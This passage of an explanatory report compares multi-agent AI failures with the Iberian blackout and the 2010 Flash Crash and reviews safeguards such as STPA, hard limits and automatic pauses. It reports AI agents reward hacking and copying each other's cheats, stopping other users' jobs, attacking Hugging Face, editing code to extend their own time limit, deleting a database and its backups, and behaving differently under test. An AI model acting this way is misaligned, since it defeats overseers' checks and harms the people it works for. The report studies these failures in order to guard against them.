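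Red Eléctrica's strongest evidence is a simulation by panel members from outside the company, in which there was no blackout when the conventional plants absorbed more reactive power. This makes it likely that the plants' shortfall was necessary for the collapse. Other causes may also have been necessary, because more absorption by reactors or solar plants would also have lowered the voltage.

Red Eléctrica also argues that no grid operator plans for so many failures at once. The company counts at least nine incorrect disconnections, but the *N-1 criterion* that grids follow only requires them to survive the loss of any one component. However, N-1 is most useful when failures are independent, and these plants were responding to the same rising voltage. EPRI, a power research institute, found that Spain's grid had repeatedly exceeded its voltage limits before, and that overvoltage protection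 had often disconnected plants and customers.

Red Eléctrica couldn't fix some of the weaknesses alone. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, says that the company had already identified the lack of voltage control by renewable plants and was waiting for regulatory approval to change the rules. The panel's analysis showed that much more inertia, the resistance to sudden frequency changes that heavy spinning generators provide, wouldn't have kept Spain in step with Europe. UKERC rejects the popular explanation that the grid had too little inertia.

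The legal question is still open. Spain's competition and markets regulator began cases against Red Eléctrica and the large generating companies in April 2026. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that by December the regulator had calculated the first fines, for minor breaches. Only three cases are classed as very serious, and one of them is against Red Eléctrica's parent company. Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reports that the regulator expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last.

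### AI agents that share a resource

AI agents also act separately on shared systems when each works for a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served all the users with teams in which each user had their own agent. It tested up to five models in 77 scenarios across four settings, and in each scenario the users wanted more than the shared resource could provide.

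In a research lab, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for running AI jobs. In a software project, four programmers wanted their changes tested and merged before a release, but there wasn't time to process every change. In a clinic with a full calendar, agents for urgent patients had to move routine appointments and rebook those patients. In the last setting, personal assistants arranged a group order or booking in which one user had made a special request.

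The table compares single agents with teams whose members could message each other. The lab and software scores are percentages of the best possible result. The clinic score is the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without leaving a displaced patient unbooked.

| Setting | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 single agent | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lab | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
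| Software project | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

In the personal assistant setting, the single agent met the special request about twice as often as the team. When the agents in a team could not message each other, the team almost never met it. In the lab, these teams scored only 7 percent with Opus 5 and 2 percent with Sonnet 5.

Delay was part of the problem in the personal assistant setting. The special request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the final order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before the message entered its context. In those cases, it met the request 19 to 36 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 56 to 68 percent when it had the message. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases with the agent blocked from ordering while it had unread messages, and 73 percent succeeded. Without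 the block, 46 percent of reruns succeeded, so the block accounted for only part of the improvement.

In the lab, larger teams did worse largely because fewer agents acted. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four (between two and three agents) to 10 percent in teams of sixteen (between one and two). Agents running some other models interfered with each other instead. The GPT and Qwen teams stopped or shrank another user's job without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 teams never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so interference that helped the group could still hurt the user whose job was stopped or shrunk.

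More communication didn't always help. In the clinic, agents could read shared patient notes, and teams using four of the five models did at least as well without messaging as with it. Instructions mattered more. When Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from any caller, and finish the booking before ending the call, the Opus 5 team's score rose to 95 percent. That was higher than the single agent's score, but the single agent hadn't received those instructions. The original gap therefore arose partly because agents were too reluctant to move routine appointments.

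Identical agents can also fail by all making the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents tried to complete eight jobs. Groups using a model called Sol completed an average of 6.0 jobs. The average fell to 5.1 when every agent in a group received the same number in its prompt, and rose to 7.3 when each received a different number. The overall share of agents choosing the main option hardly changed, so the different numbers seem to have helped by spreading choices more evenly across groups. Another model, Haiku, always chose the same option, whatever number it received.

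### How far the grid comparison goes

Each agent in *Worse Together*, like each of the Spanish power plants, followed a reasonable local aim and had no duty to look after the shared resource. An assistant that orders before reading its messages is also acting on outdated information, like the three controllers on the tank.

But *Worse Together* doesn't show a cascade. In Spain, each disconnection was physically linked to the next, whereas in the lab, one agent's failure to act didn't force the others to stop. The lab teams' main weakness was closer to diffusion of responsibility, and adding a lead agent improved their scores at every team size. Teams of four and eight even outscored the single agent when their lead was told to put the most valuable work first.

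The remedy of using one controller for everything also transfers poorly from one kind of system to another. A single AI agent can read sixteen researchers' requests and rank them, but on a power grid, voltage needs local control, and a relay can't wait for instructions from a distant control room. Even where a single AI agent can do the job, it has to decide whose request loses, and users with competing interests may not agree to share it.

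## How agents amplify and copy one another's behaviour

In the Spanish blackout, each power plant that disconnected raised the voltage at others. Agents can also trigger one another without a physical link, if each treats the others' actions as information. A trading program may take heavy trading as a sign that it can sell more without moving the price, and a coding agent may take a teammate's accepted work as a sign of what the rules allow. Both inferences are reasonable if the others acted independently, but if the others are reacting to the same signal or to the agent itself, selling or cheating can keep growing without anyone planning it.

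### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell 5 to 6 percent within minutes and then recovered almost completely, with no news to explain either movement. The fall began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Many investors use E-minis to bet on the whole share market or to insure against a fall in it, so the E-mini's price usually moves before share prices do.

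That September, the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the SEC, published a joint report on the crash. According to the report, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. New York time, to protect itself against a fall in the value of shares it owned. It used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly that used up the order. Unlike the old code at Knight Capital, the algorithm was doing what its users had set it to do.

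*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) uses exchange records that identify the account behind every trade. The 16 accounts it classes as high-frequency traders traded far more often than any others but never held many contracts for long. As the price fell, these accounts bought about 3,000 contracts in ten minutes. Some then began selling quickly to reduce their holdings, often to other high-frequency traders, who didn't want to keep the contracts either. Kirilenko and colleagues call this a "hot potato" effect. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, the group traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of all trading, while its total holdings changed by only about 200.

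The market therefore looked busy just as it was running out of buyers. Over the whole episode, the number of contracts traded per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. But by 2:45:28, outstanding orders to buy had fallen below 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. Traders call a market *liquid* if they can buy or sell a large amount without moving the price much. On 6 May, liquidity fell while volume rose. The two often rise together, which is why someone might base a selling rule on volume.

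### How the volume rule feeds on itself

An algorithm that sells 9 percent of the previous minute's volume will sell 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 trade, and 2,700 after a minute in which 30,000 trade. It will sell the same amount whether the extra 20,000 in volume comes from new buyers or from 1,000 contracts that each changed hands 20 times. Under this rule, the 27,000 contracts that the high-frequency traders traded in those 14 seconds would lead the algorithm to sell about 2,400 more, although those traders had bought only about 200 more than they sold.

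The higher figure in the example is realistic. The fund's algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45. If it kept to its target, about 390,000 contracts traded in that time, or 29,000 a minute.

The algorithm's own sales also count towards the volume it follows. Suppose other business accounts for 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the algorithm sells changes hands *m* times within the minute, including the original sale. If *S* is the number it sells in one minute, it sells this many in the next:

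0.09 × (10,000 + *m* × *S*)

| Times each contract changes hands | Where the algorithm's sales settle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 989 a minute |
| 5 | 1,636 a minute |
| 10 | 9,000 a minute |
| 12 | They keep growing until the order runs out |

The algorithm's sales grow without limit once 0.09 × *m* exceeds 1, which happens when each contract changes hands more than 11 times. The algorithm could also do a lot of damage below this threshold, because going from five trades per contract to ten raises its sales more than fivefold. Chains of power plant disconnections have a similar threshold.

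We don't know how many trades each of the fund's contracts set off. Kirilenko and colleagues put the increase in trading volume at 14 times the size of the fund's order, but some of that trading may have been unrelated to the order. The feedback may therefore have sped up the selling without becoming self-sustaining.

### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The exchange had designed it for *stop orders*, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. One stop order can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The safeguard halts trading if such a chain would move the E-mini's price by more than six index points. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the halt, according to the later, journal version of the paper by Kirilenko and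 colleagues. The market then reopened with an auction that set a single starting price.

The pause ended the loop by stopping the trades that drove it, and it gave buyers time to return. The E-mini had fallen 5.1 percent in 13 minutes. After trading resumed at 2:45:33, its price steadied and then rose 6.4 percent in 23 minutes.

Selling continued during the recovery, but buying rose to match it. During the fall, accounts that were mainly selling that day sold about 84,000 more contracts than they bought. During the recovery, they sold another 110,000 net, at roughly three-quarters of the earlier rate per minute. Net purchases by accounts that were mainly buying rose from about 50,000 contracts during the fall to 110,000 during the recovery.

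The pause covered only the E-mini, and many individual shares and funds had their worst price swings after it. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below their 2:40 levels. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from about $40 to one cent and back within four minutes.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, question whether the pause caused the recovery. They found that as the crash began, trades in a large S&P 500 fund started reaching the public price feed late. When the delay reached 90 seconds, shortly after the pause, the late trades began to be labelled as delayed, and prices immediately started to recover. Traders may have withdrawn because they couldn't trust the prices they saw, and returned once they knew which ones were old. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary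 and accept that the late reports may only have been a symptom of fast trading. They also say that the pause may have been necessary to give the labels time to appear.

### How much each cause mattered

The joint report gives most weight to the fund's order, which came when traders were already nervous and buyers were becoming scarce. Aldrich and colleagues found this account consistent with the full record of orders, and built a simulation in which a large sale under similar conditions produces a crash. But Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that several market participants denied that the sale was the cause.

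The high-frequency traders probably made the fall worse without starting it. In the later version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues found that the traders' buying and selling had the same relationship to the price during the fall as on the three previous days. The traders also couldn't have absorbed the fund's order, because as a group they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. But around the bottom of the fall, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices dropped further as they sold.

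US authorities later accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, to push the price down. According to the CFTC's complaint, as quoted by Nautilus, this "directly contributed" to the crash. Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders caused the crash. The orders were far from the current price, and in the data they studied, orders that far away had almost no relationship with how the price moved next. They can't rule out that some trading algorithm was reacting to such orders, because nobody outside the firms knows what the algorithms were programmed to do.

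Menkveld and Yueshen give another explanation in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*. They argue that traders who normally link markets by buying in one and selling in another stopped doing so, which left the fund selling only to the few buyers left in its own market.

These accounts are mostly compatible. A large order, a rule that ignored price, traders who passed contracts around, and a break between markets could each have made the others worse. The crash happened only once, so we can't tell how far prices would have fallen without any one of these factors.

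### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

With AI agents, researchers can repeat a situation hundreds of times and change one detail. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that did this with six commercial models. *Reward hacking* means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid fixed each experiment's design and predictions in advance. The experiments involved about 20,000 agents, counting an agent once for each round in which it submitted work.

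Each agent had to complete a programming task with one faulty test, which any correct solution would fail. Agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test, for example by making its program return the wrong answer that the test required.

When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents running the same model into teams. Each team had a shared file that showed each teammate's code from the previous round and whether the automatic tests had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

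This comparison doesn't prove that seeing the first cheat caused the later ones. Some problems may be easier to cheat on, which would make both first and later cheats more common on those problems. To rule this out, Vaid wrote the shared file in advance and varied the number of accepted cheats in it. The table shows how often agents cheated.

| Model | No cheat in the file | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
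|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The file was the only thing that differed, so the cheats in it must have caused the increase. Luna's 44 percent cheating rate without any cheat in view was caused by a sentence telling agents that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions included this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty file and instructions without the sentence.

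### Permission or method

An agent that sees an accepted cheat learns that the system allows cheating and how to do it. Vaid separated these two effects by showing agents the same code with different labels. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96 to 68 percent, so part of the effect came from apparent permission. The rate was still far above that of agents working alone. A rejected cheat still shows other agents a way to pass the test. When an AI reviewer replaced the automatic tests, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated.

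A warning from an honest teammate worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. After one warning in the team's chat, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled and 82 percent when it was labelled "accepted".

Agents also carried the behaviour to new work. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70 percent cheated on the next, even though the shared file was now empty. The rate was 32 percent among agents that had never seen an accepted cheat. The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

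Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But in a study by Hu and colleagues, which Vaid cites, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so how models compare may depend on the task. Most of Vaid's experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, and all of them used programming problems with a faulty test.

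### Spread through larger groups

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds on one of the two problems.

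The network figures are weaker evidence of cause than the planted files, because Vaid chose where to put the first cheater but not which agents would have cheating neighbours later. The planted cheater also can't explain all the early cheating. It had six neighbours, about 3 percent of the 191 agents that weren't planted, but 11 percent cheated in the first round after its cheat appeared. Honest failures may also lead agents to cheat. In Vaid's test of this, 14 percent of agents cheated when they saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those with an empty file. On the other problem, only the planted agent cheated in any round.

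Cheating has also spread among agents when no one planted it. The technology site tbreak describes a case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which 100 agents worked on a set of proofs and shared what they learned. They had solved 37 problems honestly when one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. With that trick, the group cleared the other 34 in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents objected or warned others, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

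In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a report for METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents were in contact with one another, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that we don't know how much of this was due to agents influencing one another, because those already looking for ways to cheat were the most likely to come into contact with the others.

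### What a supervisor of single agents would miss

A supervisor checking the high-frequency traders one at a time on 6 May would probably have found nothing unusual. Kirilenko and colleagues plotted the group's holdings on four days and noted that a reader couldn't tell which was the day of the crash without the dates and prices. A limit on each account's holdings wouldn't have helped, because these accounts were selling to keep their holdings small.

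A supervisor can detect the problem by dividing the change in the group's holdings by the amount it traded. In the 14 seconds before the pause, this ratio was about 200 contracts to 27,000, or 0.7 percent. High-frequency traders always have a low ratio, since they buy and sell all day and keep little, so a supervisor has to compare it with what is normal for them. Kirilenko and colleagues did this and found that the group was passing contracts around far more than on the previous three days. To do so, they needed to know who made each trade. The exchange and the CFTC had that information, but a trading firm could identify only its own trades.

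Firms could see other warning signs, such as the shrinking number of orders to buy. An INSEAD Knowledge article on research into links between markets reports that prices on different exchanges drifted apart just before the crash, and that the shares in which this happened first were also the first to crash. Counting messages would have been less useful. Aldrich and colleagues compared 6 May with a day in August 2011 when the exchange handled a record number of messages, and the largest burst came on the 2011 day, when there was no crash.

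Testing each AI agent alone can be badly misleading, as the rise from 7 to 94 percent shows. Software that looks for copied text may not help either, because in the experiment where Vaid checked, every agent that cheated had written its own code. A supervisor would do better to record which agents have seen which work, and compare those that have seen a suspicious solution with those that haven't. Knowing how fast cheating spreads also helps. In the networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters grew by an average of about 40 percent a round, so a supervisor who found 11 percent of agents cheating and treated them as isolated cases would soon have had nearly three times as many.

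A sudden rise in the number of solved problems deserves the same attention, since 34 proofs in 27 minutes is one every 48 seconds. But a good method and a way to cheat may spread in the same pattern, with one agent succeeding first and the rest quickly following. A supervisor can use these measures to see that a behaviour is spreading, but someone then has to examine a few of the solutions, or run tests that the agents haven't seen, to find out whether the agents are cheating.

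## Which safeguards work and whether they carry over to AI agent teams

A supervisor who discovers that selling or cheating is spreading from agent to agent still needs a way to stop it. Operators and engineers have several safeguards against this and other failures of shared control, but each can cause new problems.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Failure it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| One owner for the whole system's safety | Each party leaves a check to the others | Everything depends on one person, who may be overloaded |
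| Precedence rule | Two sources give opposite instructions | People obey the favoured source when it is wrong |
| Display of all the agents' states | People act on a false belief about a mode | People trust a display that is wrong or out of date |
| Hard limit | One error leads to a huge loss | Many limits act at once and disrupt the system |
| Automatic pause | Agents react to one another faster than people can step in | People or agents rush to act before the pause |
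| Staffing limit | An operator has too many agents to follow | Work piles up, and staff come under pressure to rush |
| Joint drill | People have never practised a takeover together | Staff prepare for the drill and not for the real event |

### Finding unsafe actions in advance

Before choosing a safeguard, engineers need to know which actions could do harm. The *STPA Handbook* teaches a method for finding them, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control loops, showing who can give which commands and what feedback each controller gets. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, mistime it, or stop it too soon or too late. Finally, they work out what could lead a controller to do each of these things.

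In the earlier water tank example, the inlet agent adds water to keep the tank 60 percent full, and the outlet agent closes the drain at 20 percent to protect a pump. Suppose a cleaner sometimes works inside the empty tank, with the pump switched off, and the operator can lock the inlet shut.

| Action | Unsafe to give | Unsafe to withhold | Mistimed | Stopped too soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator locks the inlet | While the drain is open and the outlet agent is in manual mode, so the pump runs dry | When a cleaner is about to go in, so the inlet agent refills the tank | After the cleaner has gone in | While the cleaner is still inside |
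| Inlet agent adds water | While the cleaner is inside | When the drain is open and the level is low, so the pump runs dry | After the pump has run dry | Before the water covers the pump |
| Outlet agent closes the drain | While the inlet is stuck open, so the tank overflows | When the level reaches 20 percent, so the pump runs dry | After the level has fallen below 20 percent | Before the tank has refilled |

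The operator's row leads to the requirement that the inlet stay locked from before the cleaner goes in until after they come out. The plant could meet it with a padlock whose key the cleaner carries.

In the table's first entry, locking the inlet is unsafe only because the outlet agent is in manual mode. An analyst who studied one agent at a time could easily miss this. Researchers have therefore extended STPA to search for unsafe combinations of actions, including those that arise from gaps or overlaps in authority. Checking combinations takes more work, since 20 actions make 190 pairs.

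*System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts STPA to mode confusion, using the Boeing 777's autopilot as an example. STPA describes what each controller believes about the system, so analysts can ask which false belief would make an unsafe action seem right and what feedback would correct it. For instance, the tank's operator might leave the inlet unlocked after misreading the panel's single lamp, so the analysis would produce a requirement for one lamp per agent.

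The best evidence for STPA comes from aviation. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project in which specialists from five agencies, including the FAA and NASA, applied STPA to real systems that had already gone through standard safety assessments. Without knowing what had later gone wrong with those systems, the specialists found real flaws that the earlier teams had missed. However, a fresh team using any method might have found something new, Thomas co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, and many of the project's conclusions are the participants' opinions.

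STPA is laborious. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), an analysis of a system with only 5 components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios for how they might happen. Language models can do some of this work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that they were effective at going through a checklist of unsafe actions. But they can make mistakes, so *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to the analysis tool itself. One hazard it identifies is that the tool could email a report with unresolved errors.

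AI agents are harder to analyse than a tank because nobody can list everything they might do. An analyst can still list the agents' tools and ask when it would be unsafe for an agent to send an email, delete a file or start another agent.

### One owner and a fixed order of priority

In the sepsis experiment, naming a safety lead raised the team's score with four of the five models. Whoever is responsible for safety also needs enough time and working equipment, and the controller on duty before the Überlingen collision was short of both.

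Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, recommends that organisations decide who has the authority to halt an AI agent, revoke its access or make it redo its work. It also recommends that employers treat this as part of the person's job and set aside time for it.

When an AI agent shuts down, any agents it started may keep running with nobody in charge. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends that each agent pass a shutdown signal to the agents it started, and that agents have a time limit in case the signal never arrives. It also recommends that organisations link every agent to a named person and give each agent its own login, so that person can trace what it did.

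A precedence rule lets people act without working out who is right, as the TCAS rule does for pilots. AI agents need one because language models rarely check whether the sender of an instruction had the authority to give it. Reid and colleagues describe the *confused deputy* problem, in which an agent that isn't allowed to do something gets another agent that is allowed to do it.

Telling an agent in its prompt whom to obey is a weak safeguard, because the agent reads that rule alongside every other message, and a persuasive message may override it. TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, doesn't have this weakness because pilots can't persuade it to change its advice. A stronger safeguard is to have separate software check, before each sensitive action, whether the person behind the request has the authority to make it. Each agent should also pass on only the permissions that the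 next agent needs. These checks don't stop a manager with full authority from giving a bad instruction.

### Displays of what the agents are doing

During the 2003 blackout, a shared display of which lines were working could have corrected false beliefs in three control rooms. An AI agent team already records most of what it does, but the record is too long to read. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, whose five agents had to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take a user half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

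Reid and colleagues suggest mapping which agents are passing information to which, and putting every handover in a fixed form that names the sender, the recipient and the task. This would show a supervisor where to look, but not whether the information was true.

A display can even make a false belief look official. In mid-2025, an agent in a public experiment called the AI Village invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent to look it up. The second agent created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents that found the file took it as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. A screen showing the team's files would have included the empty file. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend recording who created each file and on what evidence.

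Checking the final result isn't always enough either. In a biology lab that Passi and Singh studied, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used one fly's data to represent the whole group, but its answer still passed the test because that fly happened to be close to the average.

For another task, a researcher in the lab used a simple graph of a fly's left and right front legs. The legs alternate when a fly walks, so he could see at a glance if the data had gone badly wrong. A supervisor of many agents needs cues like this one, but only someone who knows the subject can design them. These cues also miss some errors. The graph would still look right if the agent had shifted every label by one video frame.

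### Hard limits

A hard limit works even when nobody is watching. At Citigroup, existing controls blocked $255 billion of the mistaken $444 billion basket, but the other $189 billion reached the trading algorithm because a limit was missing. The relays that disconnected Spanish power plants were also hard limits, and they helped cause a blackout because many of them acted at about the same voltage. A company that gave all its AI agents the same daily spending limit could have a similar problem if they all reached it on a busy day and stopped halfway through their work.

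An AI agent may also be able to change the limit. Passi and Singh report that Sakana AI, a Japanese company, tested a system for automating research with a time limit on each experiment. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. Unlike a relay, an agent with a coding tool might rewrite its own settings, so the limit has to be somewhere the agent can't edit.

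*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes using STPA to find dangerous actions and then controlling which data can pass from one tool to another. For example, software could block an agent that had read customer records from sending email outside the company. If the software works, the email is blocked even if another agent persuades the first to send it. A language model that reviewed each email would catch only some of the leaks.

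Limits don't prevent bad decisions that are within the rules. An agent with permission to give refunds of up to $100 could give a thousand people refunds they weren't owed. A limit on the daily total would reduce the damage.

### Automatic pauses since 2010

The five-second pause during the Flash Crash stopped trading in one futures contract. US regulators have since introduced pauses for individual shares and revised the rules for stopping trading across the whole market. Since 2013, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 has usually stopped share trading for 15 minutes. A 13 percent fall stops it again, and a 20 percent fall closes the market for the day.

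The 7 percent rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. On three of those days, the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped. Investors had good reason to think that companies were worth less, so these further falls don't mean that the pauses failed. A pause can interrupt a loop in which selling causes more selling, but it can't remove an outside reason to sell.

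Separate pauses can interfere with one another. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Many funds traded far below the value of the shares they held, partly because it was hard to price a fund while some of its shares weren't trading.

China had more trouble with its new trading rules in January 2016. A 5 percent fall paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. Both happened on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended the rules. Once prices had fallen 5 percent, investors had a reason to sell before the market closed, so the pause may have made the closure more likely. Prices were also falling for other reasons, so we can't tell how much the rules contributed.

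The length of a pause may matter less for AI agents than what happens after it. Traders can use a pause to look for news and reconsider, but an agent that resumes with the same context may carry on as before. Replacing the agents may work better than waiting, because in Vaid's experiments the habit of cheating mostly didn't pass to a new agent that had only its predecessor's notes.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out two further difficulties. Somebody has to specify in advance what should trigger an automatic stop, which is hard when agents work in new situations. Undoing an agent's work also requires a safe earlier state to return to. The coding agent that deleted a company's database in nine seconds also deleted the backups, which were the obvious state to restore.

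### Staffing limits and drills

Air traffic managers already limit how much each person has to supervise. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) reports that controllers' ability to monitor aircraft is the main limit on how many an airspace can hold. Planners can adjust flights and staffing up to a week ahead to even out the workload.

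Reid and colleagues recommend something similar for AI agents. An organisation would limit how many reviews one person does in a given time, and would slow the agents down or add reviewers when requests exceed that limit. Suppose a careful review takes 30 seconds and reviewers should be busy no more than 70 percent of the time. One person can then handle 84 requests an hour. If each agent makes 20 requests an hour, or one every three minutes, one person can review the requests of four agents, compared with seven by the fan-out formula.

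This limit should be easier to apply to AI agents than to aircraft, because most software tasks can wait an hour and an aircraft in flight can't. But idle agents cost the organisation money, so it may let software approve the requests that look least risky. How well the limit works then depends on how well the software judges risk. Reid and colleagues also suggest reserving some decisions for people, which would help them retain the skill to judge the agents' work.

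Drills are useful partly because they show what people don't know, as Sarter and Woods's simulated flight did with the abandoned takeoff. It is harder to show that drills prevent accidents, because serious accidents are rare and organisations that run good drills probably take other precautions.

For AI agents, Reid and colleagues recommend planting known errors in the work that people review and counting how many the reviewers catch. In another exercise, reviewers reconstruct a finished job and say where someone could have stepped in. Testers can also make one agent unavailable or give two agents contradictory results to see whether the team recovers.

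An organisation can repeat such tests thousands of times, which no power company can do with a real grid. But the agents may not behave normally in a test. They may behave well because they recognise it, or they may conclude that nothing around them is real and act harmfully, as the two newer Claude models did in Anthropic's simulation.

### AI advice in grid control rooms

TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany, has put one of the first AI advice tools into a grid control room. The tool, GridOptions, suggests ways to prevent overloaded lines over the next 24 hours. It gives evidence for and against several options, so operators do more than accept or reject a single recommendation. Its designers hope this will stop operators from relying on the tool too much or too little.

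For *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (2026), Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos asked operators at TenneT to think aloud in two sessions. They found that the help operators need depends on how far ahead they are planning. When operators plan a day ahead, forecasts disagree but there is time to explore them. In an emergency, operators know what is wrong and need one workable plan quickly.

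Koster and colleagues therefore propose that operators tell the AI what to work on. In one of their scenarios, an operator asks for a plan for a single region and wants it in under five minutes. GridOptions doesn't yet allow this. The paper is a design study and doesn't measure whether operators make better decisions with the tool.

AI4REALNET, a European research project, is developing AI assistance for power grids, railways and air traffic. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, its progress report, says the project had improved its simulators and defined 62 measures and 12 scenarios for testing by September 2025. The report doesn't mention any trials in working control rooms, so it can't show whether the methods help operators on a real shift.

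Operators who are out of the loop need time to study a problem before they take over. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a grid agent, designed by Marot and colleagues, that gives them this time by raising an alarm in advance when it has low confidence in its own action. In Bainbridge's account, plant operators allowed themselves 15 to 30 minutes to do this, so a warning of a few seconds would achieve little.

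OpenAI's agents did not check with a person before they attacked Hugging Face. The journalist Ezra Klein, quoted in Fowler's *Fragments* (2026), observed that they posted a huge number of messages to one another but never asked a person whether they should be doing so. Developers could train agents to ask, but this only works if an agent recognises that it is unsure, and language models often misstate their confidence. Mythos 5 was confident that its surroundings were simulated, so a warning based on low confidence might never have been triggered.

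### Whether people can oversee large agent teams

Passi and Singh write that oversight "becomes nominal" when users have too little visibility or control. A pause button doesn't help a user who can't tell when to press it. They want developers to make agents' work easier to inspect, and employers to give supervisors more time and authority. Their case studies come from one biology lab, so they show how oversight can fail but not how often it fails in large teams.

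The management scholar Tom Davenport goes further in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026), arguing that "large swarms of agents should be outlawed" because people can follow only a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". This figure is his own judgement, though it isn't far from the four to six robots with which operators did best in Crandall and colleagues' experiment.

A ban on large agent teams would stop some valuable work. Davenport himself notes that about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematics problem. A limit on team size would also not cover agents that belong to different owners. A thousand people with one agent each could create a large group that nobody supervises, much as separate trading firms did in the Flash Crash.

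Others would automate the fast responses and leave people to set goals and limits. The panel on the Iberian blackout counted manually switched reactors among the causes, and nobody could have switched them fast enough in the final seconds. Baum and colleagues apply the same idea to AI agents by proposing that deployers set rules in advance. But automation doesn't remove human error. People had given some of Spain's automatic relays the wrong settings.

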